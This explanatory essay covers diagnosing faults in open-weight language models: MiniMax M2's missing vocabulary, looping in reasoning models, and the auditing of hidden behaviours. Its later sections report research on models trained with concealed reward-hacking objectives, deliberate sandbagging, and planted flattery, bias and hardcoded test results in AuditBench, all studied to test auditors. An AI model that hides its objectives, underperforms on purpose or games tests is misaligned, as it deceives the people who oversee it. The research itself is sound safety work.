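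The repair also affected a fault that MiniMax had treated as separate. Users had complained that M2.5, a later model in the series, sometimes mixed other languages into Japanese conversations. MiniMax sampled 100 answers to each of three prompts at a temperature of 1 and counted those containing characters from the wrong language.

| Prompt | Wrong characters | Baseline | With vocabulary data |
|---|---|---|---|
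| Japanese question about gifts of money at New Year | Russian | 47% | 1% |
| Japanese question about the shrine on Mount Fuji | Russian | 5% | 1% |
| Korean request for a short story | Chinese | 49% | 38% |

The fall from 47% to 1% is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from a single question. On the Mount Fuji question, the baseline made the mistake only five times in 100, so we can't use the 47% to estimate how often the model mixed languages in general.

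MiniMax gives two different baselines for Korean. Its table says 49%, while the text below says 30% and calls the repaired model's 38% "on par" with that. The repair looks helpful if the baseline was 49% and slightly harmful if it was 30%. With 100 answers from each model, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the first about 12% of the time and the second about 23% of the time. Neither gap is good evidence of an effect, so whichever baseline is correct, MiniMax may be right that Korean confusion mainly has another cause, which it suspects is samples that mix Chinese and Korean. The drift figures don't settle the question. Korean had the smallest share of tokens below 0.95, but its average cosine, 0.9812, was lower than that of every other language in the comparison except Japanese.

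MiniMax also ran 16 targeted tests, and the repaired model passed 13 while the baseline passed four. It chose several because earlier models had failed them and others because their tokens had drifted far, so the scores don't measure how well either model writes rare words in general. The account describes ten cases individually. The repaired model passed all ten and the baseline passed one. If those ten are among the 16, each model passed three of the other six, and the repaired model's whole advantage comes from the cases MiniMax chose to describe.

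The experiment is good evidence that missing vocabulary in the training data caused the fault, because MiniMax added the vocabulary and the fault went away. It is weaker evidence that the drift of the output vectors was the mechanism, because the 500 conversations trained the whole network to copy rare tokens and could have changed other layers as well. MiniMax gives no general benchmark scores for the repaired model, so readers can't tell whether the extra data harmed anything else. All the results come from the company, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment without its base model and fine-tuning data.

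### Which steps outsiders could have taken

MiniMax does not appear to have published a base model for M2. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* lists an older model, MiniMax-Text-01, as the base, with a question mark. Text-01 is an unlikely candidate because it alternates between two kinds of attention, while *The MiniMax-M2 Series* states that M2 uses full attention in every layer. ehartford asked for Text-01's base weights in *base model*, and MiniMax replied that it had no plan to release them.

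On M2's Hugging Face page, the user Pep0pi had also asked what training data MiniMax used and how much, and another user, jasonface, had requested 2,000 training samples to help make a compressed version of the model. The technical report later described the kinds of data in general terms, but a general description can't show how often one name occurs.

| Step in the investigation | Possible for outsiders? |
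|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault and read the probability of 嘉祺 | Yes |
| Find that 嘉祺 is a single token | Yes, from the tokenizer |
| Check the length and neighbours of its input vector | Yes, in the finished model |
| Check its present neighbours in the output layer | Yes |
| Test whether the base model can write the name | No, without base weights |
| Measure how far the output vectors turned | No, without base weights |
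| Count the samples that contain 嘉祺 | No, without the training data |
| Repeat the fine-tuning with added vocabulary | No, but they could train the finished model further |

Outsiders could still have come close to MiniMax's explanation by asking M2 to repeat each of its 200,064 tokens, with greedy decoding, and sorting the failures by type. A list full of Japanese blog phrases, Wikipedia templates and spam would suggest that the model had lost the ability to write words that are common on the web but rare in conversations with an assistant.

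They could then compare each token's neighbours in the two tables. For 嘉祺, the input neighbours are names, while the output neighbours include nonsense strings and markers that belong to programming tools. Token numbers help identify the markers. For example, a tokenizer file for M2.5 on Hugging Face lists 200052 as the marker that opens a tool call. A mismatch like this would suggest that the output vector had changed after the model learned the name, but without the base model nobody could rule out that the vector had always been poor.

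Researchers could also freeze the rest of the network and train only the output vector for 嘉祺 on a few sentences about TNT. If the model then wrote the name in answers to new questions, changing one of its 200,064 output vectors would be enough to restore it. This would not prove that the vector was the original fault, since the new one might compensate for a change in an earlier layer.

Google publishes both base and conversational versions of Gemma 3, so anyone can make the comparison that M2's users could not. Lazić and colleagues compared the two versions of the smallest model and found that the tokens whose vectors had become more alike were often pieces of web-page code or characters from non-Latin scripts. The cosine between the vectors for two pieces of code rose from −0.044 to 0.273. They thought it plausible that such tokens were rare or absent in the conversational training data,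 but wrote that they "cannot definitively verify this claim". With base weights, M2's users could have made the same comparison, but they would still have needed MiniMax's count to verify the explanation.

Outsiders may be able to check whether MiniMax has fixed the fault. The company says later updates resolved it but doesn't name them. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* dates the release of M2.5 to 12 February 2026 and M2.7 to 18 March, and the weights of both are public. Researchers could ask each model who leads TNT and have it repeat the words that failed in MiniMax's tests, which would show whether the fault was fixed by either release.

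Searching the training examples was enough to explain the missing name, but it would not have explained the habit OpenAI's models had of writing "goblin". OpenAI compared answers to the same reinforcement learning tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the "Nerdy" personality tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found many of these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. But models that already had the habit can write such examples, so the data alone would not have shown what started it.

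## Reasoning models that repeat themselves

Reasoning models from many companies sometimes repeat the same sentence or step until they reach their length limit, whereas the stray character and the missing name were faults in particular companies' models. Researchers can therefore compare many models that repeat themselves and don't have to rely on one developer's account.

A model stuck in a loop repeats the same text or reasoning step without making progress. To someone waiting for an answer, this looks much like two other problems. If a settings file lists the wrong end token, as Llama 3's did, the model finishes its answer but the program keeps generating. A model can also reason for a very long time while still making progress. Reading the raw output usually shows which problem it is, but it is worth trying a second host too, as Scout's endless "The reason)" showed.

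In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes a case of long reasoning that was not a loop. Alibaba's model was running at its default reasoning setting, which is the highest and which Guigand's template lowers. Willison asked it for code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. It used 22,276 reasoning tokens and took 21 minutes, compared with 137 seconds with reasoning switched off. When he asked for a circle, the model planned a "geometric study" with animation and spent several minutes on it.

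Willison's program at first allowed only 8,192 tokens, and the model used them all on reasoning. Someone who saw only the missing answer could easily have reported a loop. But the reasoning helped. The pelican was the best Willison had got from a model on his own machines, and the version drawn without reasoning was clearly worse. He recommends a lower reasoning setting, which requires no change to the weights.

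Some cases are harder to classify because a model can keep rewording the same idea. *Is Your Model Thinking or Just Stagnating?* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for telling useful reasoning from stagnation. For most purposes, researchers simply count exact repeats.

### How often models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models on the 60 problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They collected 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times.

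The rule is strict to avoid false alarms. When the team tried a looser rule that counted any 10-gram appearing ten times, the rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. The team read answers that only the looser rule had caught and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a calculation that kept reusing one long expression. Changing the strict rule slightly made little difference to the results.

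| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answers with loops at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 | 10% |
| QwQ | 32 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 | 45% |

Within each family, the larger models looped less. All nine models looped less as the temperature rose, and loops largely disappeared at high temperatures. But the small OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ, so a higher temperature did not make them reason as efficiently.

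OpenThinker3's developers trained both versions, the students, on outputs from QwQ, the teacher. The smaller student looped in 30% of its answers and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, so the extra loops must come from errors in what the student learned. Pipis and colleagues regard such errors as a key cause of looping.

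The comparison covers only one teacher and two students, both much smaller than the teacher, because the team did not test the full R1, the teacher of the R1-Distill models. But size can't fully explain the result, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 37% of its answers and QwQ-32B, which is the same size, looped in 4%.

Hard problems also produced more loops. The team ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard ones and 13% of the easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easy problems, where they more often found the answer, presented it, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." This counts as a loop under the team's rule, but the cause is probably closer to a failure to stop than to a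 failure to solve the problem.

The ordinary Phi-4 barely looped, even though the team used a looser rule for what counts as looping in models that don't write long reasoning. This suggests that the later reasoning training introduced the fault. The light reinforcement learning that turned Phi-4-reasoning into Phi-4-reasoning-plus left the rate of looping about the same.

### Steps that are hard to learn

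Pipis and colleagues propose two ways errors in learning could cause loops. The first starts when the model reaches a point in its reasoning where the right next step is hard to recognize, but an easy backward step, such as restating the problem, is always available.

Suppose the teacher goes back with probability $p$ and takes the right forward step with probability $1-p$. There are $n$ equally common situations, each with a different right step, and the student cannot tell them apart. It therefore has to use the same probabilities in all of them. If it gives the backward step the probability $q_0$ and the forward steps $q_1$ to $q_n$, its average error in training is

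$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

This error is smallest when $q_0 = p$ and every other $q_i = (1-p)/n$. The student learns the backward step correctly but divides the forward probability among all the steps it can't distinguish.

For example, a teacher might go forward 60% of the time and back 40% of the time. With ten possible forward steps, the student splits the 60% evenly, giving each of them 6%, and gives the backward step 40%. Under greedy decoding, the teacher always goes forward, but the student always goes back because 40% is more than 6%. If going back leads to the same point again, the student repeats the same steps indefinitely.

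Temperature changes the student's chance of going back as follows:

$$P_{\text{back}}(T) = \frac{0.4^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T} + 10 \times 0.06^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the student has a 40% chance of going back once and about a 0.01% chance ($0.4^{10}$) of going back ten times in a row. At 0.5, these chances rise to about 82% and 13%. A higher temperature gets the student out of the loop but doesn't help it distinguish the right forward step from the wrong ones. If only one of the ten forward steps is right and the others eventually lead back, the student at a temperature of 1 needs about 17 attempts on average, while the teacher needs fewer than two. That would explain why small models still write such long answers after they stop looping.

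To test whether a real network behaves like this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model of about 85 million parameters on a route-finding puzzle. Each puzzle is a map in which a starting point leads to a junction, where five separate paths branch off to different ends. Given the map's connections, the starting point and the destination, the model has to write a route. In the training examples, the route moves towards the destination 70% of the time and jumps back to the start the other 30%.

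The only hard choice is at the junction, where the model has to work out which path ends at the destination. Everywhere else there is just one way forward. If the model can't work out the right path, it should give each path a probability of 14% and the jump back to the start 30%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, so it should then go back and forth between the start and the junction.

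The first version of this experiment had a bug, which Taehyun Kim pointed out. The training program was not given information about which tokens were padding, so it failed to ignore them. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models and report that some results changed but the main conclusions held. The bug did not affect their tests of existing reasoning models.

In the corrected results, the model did move back and forth between the start and the junction. With greedy decoding, it reached the destination in only 5.5% of puzzles, compared with 20% for picking a path at random. Higher temperatures shortened the loops but raised the success rate only to about 20%. The training walks never took a wrong path, so the model had not learned to try another one after a mistake.

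The team then trained a model on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths. At a temperature of 1 it succeeded 72% of the time, but its routes averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Shorter paths made the choice at the junction easier to learn, and loops almost disappeared even with greedy decoding.

### Errors that persist from one visit to the next

Loops can also arise when nothing is hard to learn. In a second version of the puzzle, the training walks took one of the five paths at random each time they reached the junction, and returned to the start only after reaching a wrong end. A perfect learner would give each path a 20% probability. The trained model came close, but it gave some paths a slightly higher probability than others, and it tended to favor the same ones when it came back to the junction.

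Greedy decoding turns a slight preference into a fixed choice. The model went down its most visited path nearly 12 times on average and solved only 44% of the puzzles. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, possibly because it was copying its own earlier move. But its second choice was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and copying can't explain that, because the model never took its second choice under greedy decoding. The preference must therefore come at least partly from what the model had learned.

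Raising the temperature works much better against this kind of error. The model solved about 99% of the puzzles at every temperature above 0 that the team tried, and at a temperature of 1 its routes were as short as the ideal ones. Training it on walks that slightly favoured untried paths removed the loops even with greedy decoding.

Persistent errors also make the 0.01% in the earlier example too low, because that calculation treats every return as a fresh draw with the same odds. Suppose instead that the model has a 70% chance of taking the backward step in half of all answers, and a 10% chance in the other half. The average is still 40%, but the chance of going back ten times in a row is about half of $0.7^{10}$, or 1.4%, which is more than 100 times higher. A model that has already gone back five times will probably do so again.

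Once a model starts repeating itself, the repetition makes it harder to stop. In two looping answers from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the loop began. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first puzzle by making one in every thousand training examples an endless loop. The model behaved almost normally at first, but the longer it had looped, the more likely it was to jump back again. Ordinary pretraining text contains some passages that repeat many times, so it could have the same effect.

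### Signs inside the model before a loop

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, looked for loops using tasks chosen to provoke them. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has seven groups of 100 problems. Three groups are long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of digits. The other four are puzzles with many dependent steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between rods.

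The team counted numerical loops, where a pattern of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens, separately from statement loops, where whole sentences repeat. The percentages below are for LoopBench at three temperatures.

| Model | Statement loops at 0.1 | at 0.6 | at 1.0 | Numerical loops at 0.1 | at 0.6 | at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4 | 44.9 | 3.9 | 30.6 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
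| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4 | 36.0 | 2.2 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 10.4 | 2.1 | 25.3 | 18.9 | 8.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 33.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 19.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |

Statement loops became rare at a temperature of 1, which is consistent with the findings of Pipis and colleagues. Numerical loops were more persistent, and in Phi-4-reasoning they became more common. The team also let the models choose from more candidate tokens at the higher temperatures, so temperature alone may not explain the changes.

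The numerical results may also include correct answers counted as loops. One sample task asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a numerical loop in a model whose tokenizer gives each digit its own token. It isn't clear how many of the 700 problems are like this, so the rates for statement loops are easier to trust.

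At a temperature of 0.6, 10.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers contained statement loops, compared with 1.7% of its base model's. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the figures were 5.4% and 0.2%. Reasoning training seems to make statement loops more common, though a base model that writes less reasoning also has fewer chances to repeat itself.

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either a model's size or whether it is distilled. They conclude that loops come from the way models generate text, not from limited capacity. Much of the apparent conflict with the first paper comes from what each team compared. Duan and colleagues looked across families and at both kinds of loop. Within the families, their statement-loop rates at 0.6 fall with size, from 10.4% to 4.3% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and from 44.9% to 36.0% among the R1-Distill-Qwen models.

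Duan and colleagues' main counterexample is a distilled model based on Qwen3-8B that rarely looped, so distillation need not cause many loops. But they did not test OpenThinker3 alongside QwQ, or any other student alongside its known teacher, so their results don't show whether students loop more than their teachers.

The second paper adds detail about what happens inside a model as a loop develops. The team studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B in detail, representing each sentence by the average of its internal vectors and sorting the sentences into 200 clusters. Before a model began to repeat itself word for word, its sentences were already cycling through the same few clusters, so it was writing new sentences with much the same content.

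Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often open an attempt at correction, became more common just before the exact repetition began, and the model's attention to them rose. After that, most of its attention went to the very beginning of the text and to the last 128 tokens. Once those recent tokens were all repeats, they made further repeats more likely. This could explain the growing confidence that Pipis and colleagues observed.

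However, the team did not change the model's attention to see whether the loops stopped. A model that can't solve a problem may write "Wait" more often and also loop more often, without its attention to "Wait" causing the loops. The sequence fits the idea that a model goes back when it can't find a useful next step, and it adds a description of how the repetition then takes hold.

### Predicting a loop

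If the content starts to repeat before the words do, a program might be able to intervene early. Duan and colleagues trained a classifier on internal vectors from normal and looping text. It distinguished the two more than 99% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a loop is easy to recognize once it has started.

To predict one, the team gave each sentence $i$ a score $x_i$ from the classifier and kept a running total:

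$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

The number $r$ is the average score of sentences from normal answers. The effect of an isolated high score on the total soon fades, but a series of high scores raises the total. The program raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, usually three to five.

Across eight models, the program warned of 64% to 76% of statement loops before the exact repetition began, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens in advance. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers. The paper calls this rate low, but about half of the answers in the test looped. Most answers in ordinary use would not, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings.

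For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the program caught 74% of loops and raised false alarms on 24% of normal answers. If 100 out of 1,000 answers were going to loop, it would catch 74 of them and interrupt 216 normal ones, so about three alarms in four would be wrong. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the program intervenes. Duan and colleagues insert an instruction to conclude and answer, which could spoil an answer that was going well. With an early warning, the share of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's looping answers that finished their reasoning rose from 80% to 88%, but they did not report how many of those answers were correct.

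Waiting until the repetition has started wastes some tokens, but it avoids most false alarms and so puts fewer good answers at risk. *Word Salad Chopper*, by Xie, Zhong and colleagues, uses a classifier to detect useless repetition as it happens, then cuts it off and prompts the model to continue.

### Temperature, penalties and retraining

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to reduce repetition, and developers commonly recommend a fairly high setting for this reason. It works best when the model's errors are small. When the model gives the right step far too little probability, a higher temperature mostly replaces loops with long, roundabout reasoning. It also makes mistakes more likely in work that needs precision.

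A repetition penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. The common version divides a positive score by a number slightly above 1. Dividing by 1.1, for example, turns a score of 10 into about 9.1, which cuts the token's odds against an unpenalized token by roughly 60%. Near the start of a loop, that may be enough to break it. But once the repeated token has a probability of 99.9%, the same cut in odds lowers its probability only to about 99.75%.

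In a long answer, nearly every common word has already appeared, so a repetition penalty penalizes the alternatives as well as the loop. It also penalizes digits and variable names that a correct calculation has to reuse. Duan and colleagues applied a penalty of 1.1 in all their tests of open-weight models, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still had statement loops in 61% of its answers at the lowest temperature. They did not run the same tests without a penalty, so it is unknown how many loops the penalty prevented.

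A method called Antidoom instead changes the weights. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026, describes how it works:

1. The model answers prompts that tend to provoke loops, at a low temperature.
2. A program looks for a passage that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters, then finds the first token of the first repeat.
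3. It collects up to 20 other tokens that the model considered probable at that point.
4. Training makes these alternatives more probable there and the token that began the loop less probable, while a penalty keeps the scores of the other tokens close to their old values.

Offering many alternatives matters because a single substitute might start a new loop. In an early version of Liquid AI's own LFM2.5-2.6B, loops most often began with the token " the", which started 11.4% of them. "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" together started only about 8%. Banning hesitation words like these would therefore have missed most of the loops, even if the words are a useful warning sign.

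Liquid AI reports that after the training, the share of looping answers fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in its own model. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% with greedy decoding. Benchmark scores rose in both models, most of all at low temperatures, and both models then did worse near a temperature of 1 than at lower ones. This suggests that, at least in these two models, much of the benefit people attribute to high temperatures comes from avoiding loops rather than exploring more ideas.

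Liquid AI has an interest in these results because it develops small models, which are especially prone to looping, and it ran all the tests itself. It attributes the higher scores entirely to the reduction in loops but describes no control in which a model received similar training at points unrelated to loops. Its rule for detecting loops is also much looser than the one Pipis and colleagues used, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable. However, the company has published the code, and Qwen3.5-4B is available for download, so outsiders can check that part of the claim.

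Liquid AI stops training when the alternatives beat the original token in 35% of the examples, because longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops. Even a successful first round can expose other tokens that start loops, so the company sometimes repeats the procedure.

### From a possible cause to the actual one

Antidoom removes loops without establishing why the model learned them, much as Perplexity removed R1's censorship without learning how DeepSeek had put it there. Pipis and colleagues know what caused the loops in their route-finding puzzles because they chose the training data themselves. But their experiment shows only that the two mechanisms can produce loops in a small network of the same general kind as real language models, and they acknowledge that loops in real models may have other causes as well.

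The paper's best evidence about a real model comes from having a teacher model, QwQ, continue an answer begun by its student, OpenThinker3-1.5B. The student was working on a problem about pairing letters into words and got stuck repeating that each word consists of two letters in order. The team cut the answer off where the final loop began and had both models continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and QwQ never did. When the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, another language model judged that one of the student's 50 continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 34 of the teacher's.

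We would expect this if useful steps had been too hard for the student to learn, if its training examples had contained few problems of this type, or if the small base model had never had the necessary knowledge. A commenter on a post by appvoid on Hugging Face suggested measuring how evenly the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens just before a loop starts. The commenter argues that if the model is already confident, the training data is the more likely cause, while an even spread would suggest that the model was uncertain what to write next. The measurement is easy and worth making, but an even spread could also result from poor or missing training examples.

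The text already in the context can also cause a loop. In a second problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeated the same mistake several times and then got stuck listing sums of three digits. When QwQ continued from there with greedy decoding, it also got stuck all five times, although it had solved the problem when it took over at an earlier point. This lends some support to the worry that Gemma 4's chat template causes loops by feeding the model's old reasoning back to it. A loop in one model's output may therefore start with text from another model or from an earlier turn in the conversation.

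To find out why OpenThinker3 loops on the problem about letters, researchers would have to look at its training examples and count how often QwQ restated the problem at similar points and how often it moved on. They could then train the same base model again with short hints added wherever the next step was hard to predict, a remedy that Pipis and colleagues suggest but did not test. If the loops became rarer while everything else in the training stayed the same, that would be good evidence that hard steps had caused them. Outside researchers cannot check Huang's suggestion that DeepSeek's models learned to end runaway lists with 极 in the same way, because DeepSeek has not released the corresponding examples and rewards.

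## Tests in which the right answer is known

Outsiders have proposed explanations for many faults in open-weight models, but developers have confirmed only a few. Meta and Microsoft accepted repairs to their settings files, and MiniMax published its own investigation. DeepSeek does not appear to have said whether Huang was right about the stray 极. Without such answers, nobody can know how many diagnoses were wrong. Faults that no user noticed leave no record, so nobody can count those either.

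Researchers can know the right answer if they plant a fault themselves and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. They can also use a model with public training data, as Rager and colleagues did when they counted the Tulu-3 topics that their crawler missed. Casademunt and colleagues used censored models, which are a partial substitute because researchers know which facts the models withhold but not how the models learned to withhold them.

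*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring procedure. They also trained it to conceal this objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded.

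Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. The result also doesn't show how much an auditor can learn from the weights, because a team that can search the training data has evidence that others, such as M2's users, lacked. Tests in which the investigators never see the training data measure this better.

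Access to the model itself also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by Taylor, Black and colleagues, in which black-box access (sending prompts and reading the answers) was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly in tests.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

AuditBench replaces the human teams with a program, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code.

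The team planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 6,000 conversations, half showing the behaviour and half ordinary. The other was to train it on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4. These documents described tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour. The Llama model then played the part of PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them to hide it, using two methods. The simpler method used example answers with the confessions removed. The other, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

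The investigator was an agent, a program in which a language model decides what to do next. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and could chat with the target but not see its training data. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if another language model judged at least one prediction to be right. Each set of tools had 896 runs, 16 on every model, but these covered only 14 behaviours.

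| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, each operated by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without a chat template. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. The automated versions use a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied inputs, then run them all on the target model and return the results.

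The three best tools all require control over the exact token sequence, but none uses the model's internals. Anyone who runs downloaded weights has that control, unlike users of many closed models. Having the weights therefore helped in AuditBench mainly by letting the investigator choose unusual inputs.

Five of the tools read or changed the model's internal activity. These tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then given the simpler training in concealment. On models trained with KTO, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

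Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. Across all the tools, the agent found an average of 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group, which learned from documents and received the simpler training in concealment. It found only 22.2% in the hardest group, which learned from conversations and was trained in concealment with KTO. With automated text completion, the agent found 86.6% in the easiest group, probably because a model trained on documents tends to write similar ones when it continues raw text. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

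User sampling could also reveal details of the training conversations. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, because it had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic. When the model had to write the user messages, it produced messages from users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on the version trained on conversations.

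AuditBench's scoring was generous, because each model had one planted behaviour and a run could count as a success even if nine of its ten predictions were wrong. The results therefore measure missed faults better than wrong diagnoses. A researcher who had to publish a single explanation would probably be right less often.

### From useful evidence to the right conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it, each with examples from the runs.

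When the agent had to operate the text completion tool itself, it didn't use it at all in two-thirds of the runs. The automated version reliably exposed certain behaviours in the models trained on documents, but the agent found these in only about 15% of runs. It also used prefilling poorly, often starting the target's answer with words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. The summaries in the table came from Petri, a program that holds test conversations with a model and reports anything worrying. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up Petri's suggestions. With the summaries, the agent identified the model that defers to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 through chat alone. But it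 identified the model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 through chat alone. Shifting a model's activity towards honesty caused a different problem, because the model often confessed to faults it did not have.

The agent also misread good evidence. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into features that researchers can label. In the model that cheats at programming problems, it found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check whether the model wrote expected test results into its programs. In another case, Petri's summaries directly described a model becoming more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

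People made a similar mistake with DeepSeek-V3.1 when they blamed the stray 极 on its token number, although the Reddit user's list pointed to a shared meaning.

The right evidence did sometimes help the agent succeed. On one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards government and AI policy. Automated text completion and automated prefilling each led to 15 successes on the same model, so the agent did not need to read the model's internal activity. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

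In AuditBench, the agent only has to identify the hidden behaviour. In most of the public cases, users had already noticed the behaviour, and the hard part was finding its cause in training. The 56 models could also be used to test how well investigators find that cause, since the team has released them with their training data. Investigators could be told the behaviour and asked whether the model learned it from documents or conversations. Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy above that would show how much the finished model reveals about its training.

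### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing for the training cause. It covers 33 models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as giving risky financial advice or believing false facts about baking cakes.

Their method compares a fine-tuned model with an earlier version of it. Both versions read the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions $j$, the researchers subtract the earlier model's internal vector from the later model's and average the results:

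$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\right)$$

Suppose the earlier model's vectors for two texts are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the later model's are (1.5, 2) and (3.5, 1). The average difference is (0.5, 0). Fine-tuning has shifted both vectors in the same direction, whatever the texts are about.

To find out what this difference means, the researchers insert it into the model's activity while the model processes a prompt that makes it repeat a word, then look at which words become probable. They also add the difference while the model answers ordinary requests. For a model that had learned a preference for cats, the most probable words in the first test included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the second, adding the difference turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into a reply about a "cozy cat coffee".

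The team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It correctly identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but did not have the results did so in 39%. On details, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

An agent could score highly without finding the training cause. The cat-loving model had been fine-tuned on number sequences, with no text about cats. It acquired the preference through subliminal learning, in which a model transmits a trait through unrelated data. One agent wrongly concluded that the model had been "finetuned for cat- and pet-centered content" but still received 5 out of 5, because the grading required it to identify only the preference.

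The method requires an earlier version of the model for comparison, but not necessarily the one from just before the fine-tuning. For five sets of false facts in two models, comparing with the base model worked about as well as comparing with the chat model, even though the difference between the base and fine-tuned models also included all of the ordinary post-training. Outsiders could therefore try the method on DeepSeek-V3.1, which has a published base model, but not on MiniMax M2, which appears to have none.

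Narrow fine-tuning seems to leave such a clear trace because all the examples share a subject, so the model can reduce its training error by always favouring that subject. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the direction in which the fine-tuned model's activity differed from the original model's, and replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along that direction with the original's. The models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary web text, as we would expect if favouring the subject was a form of overfitting.

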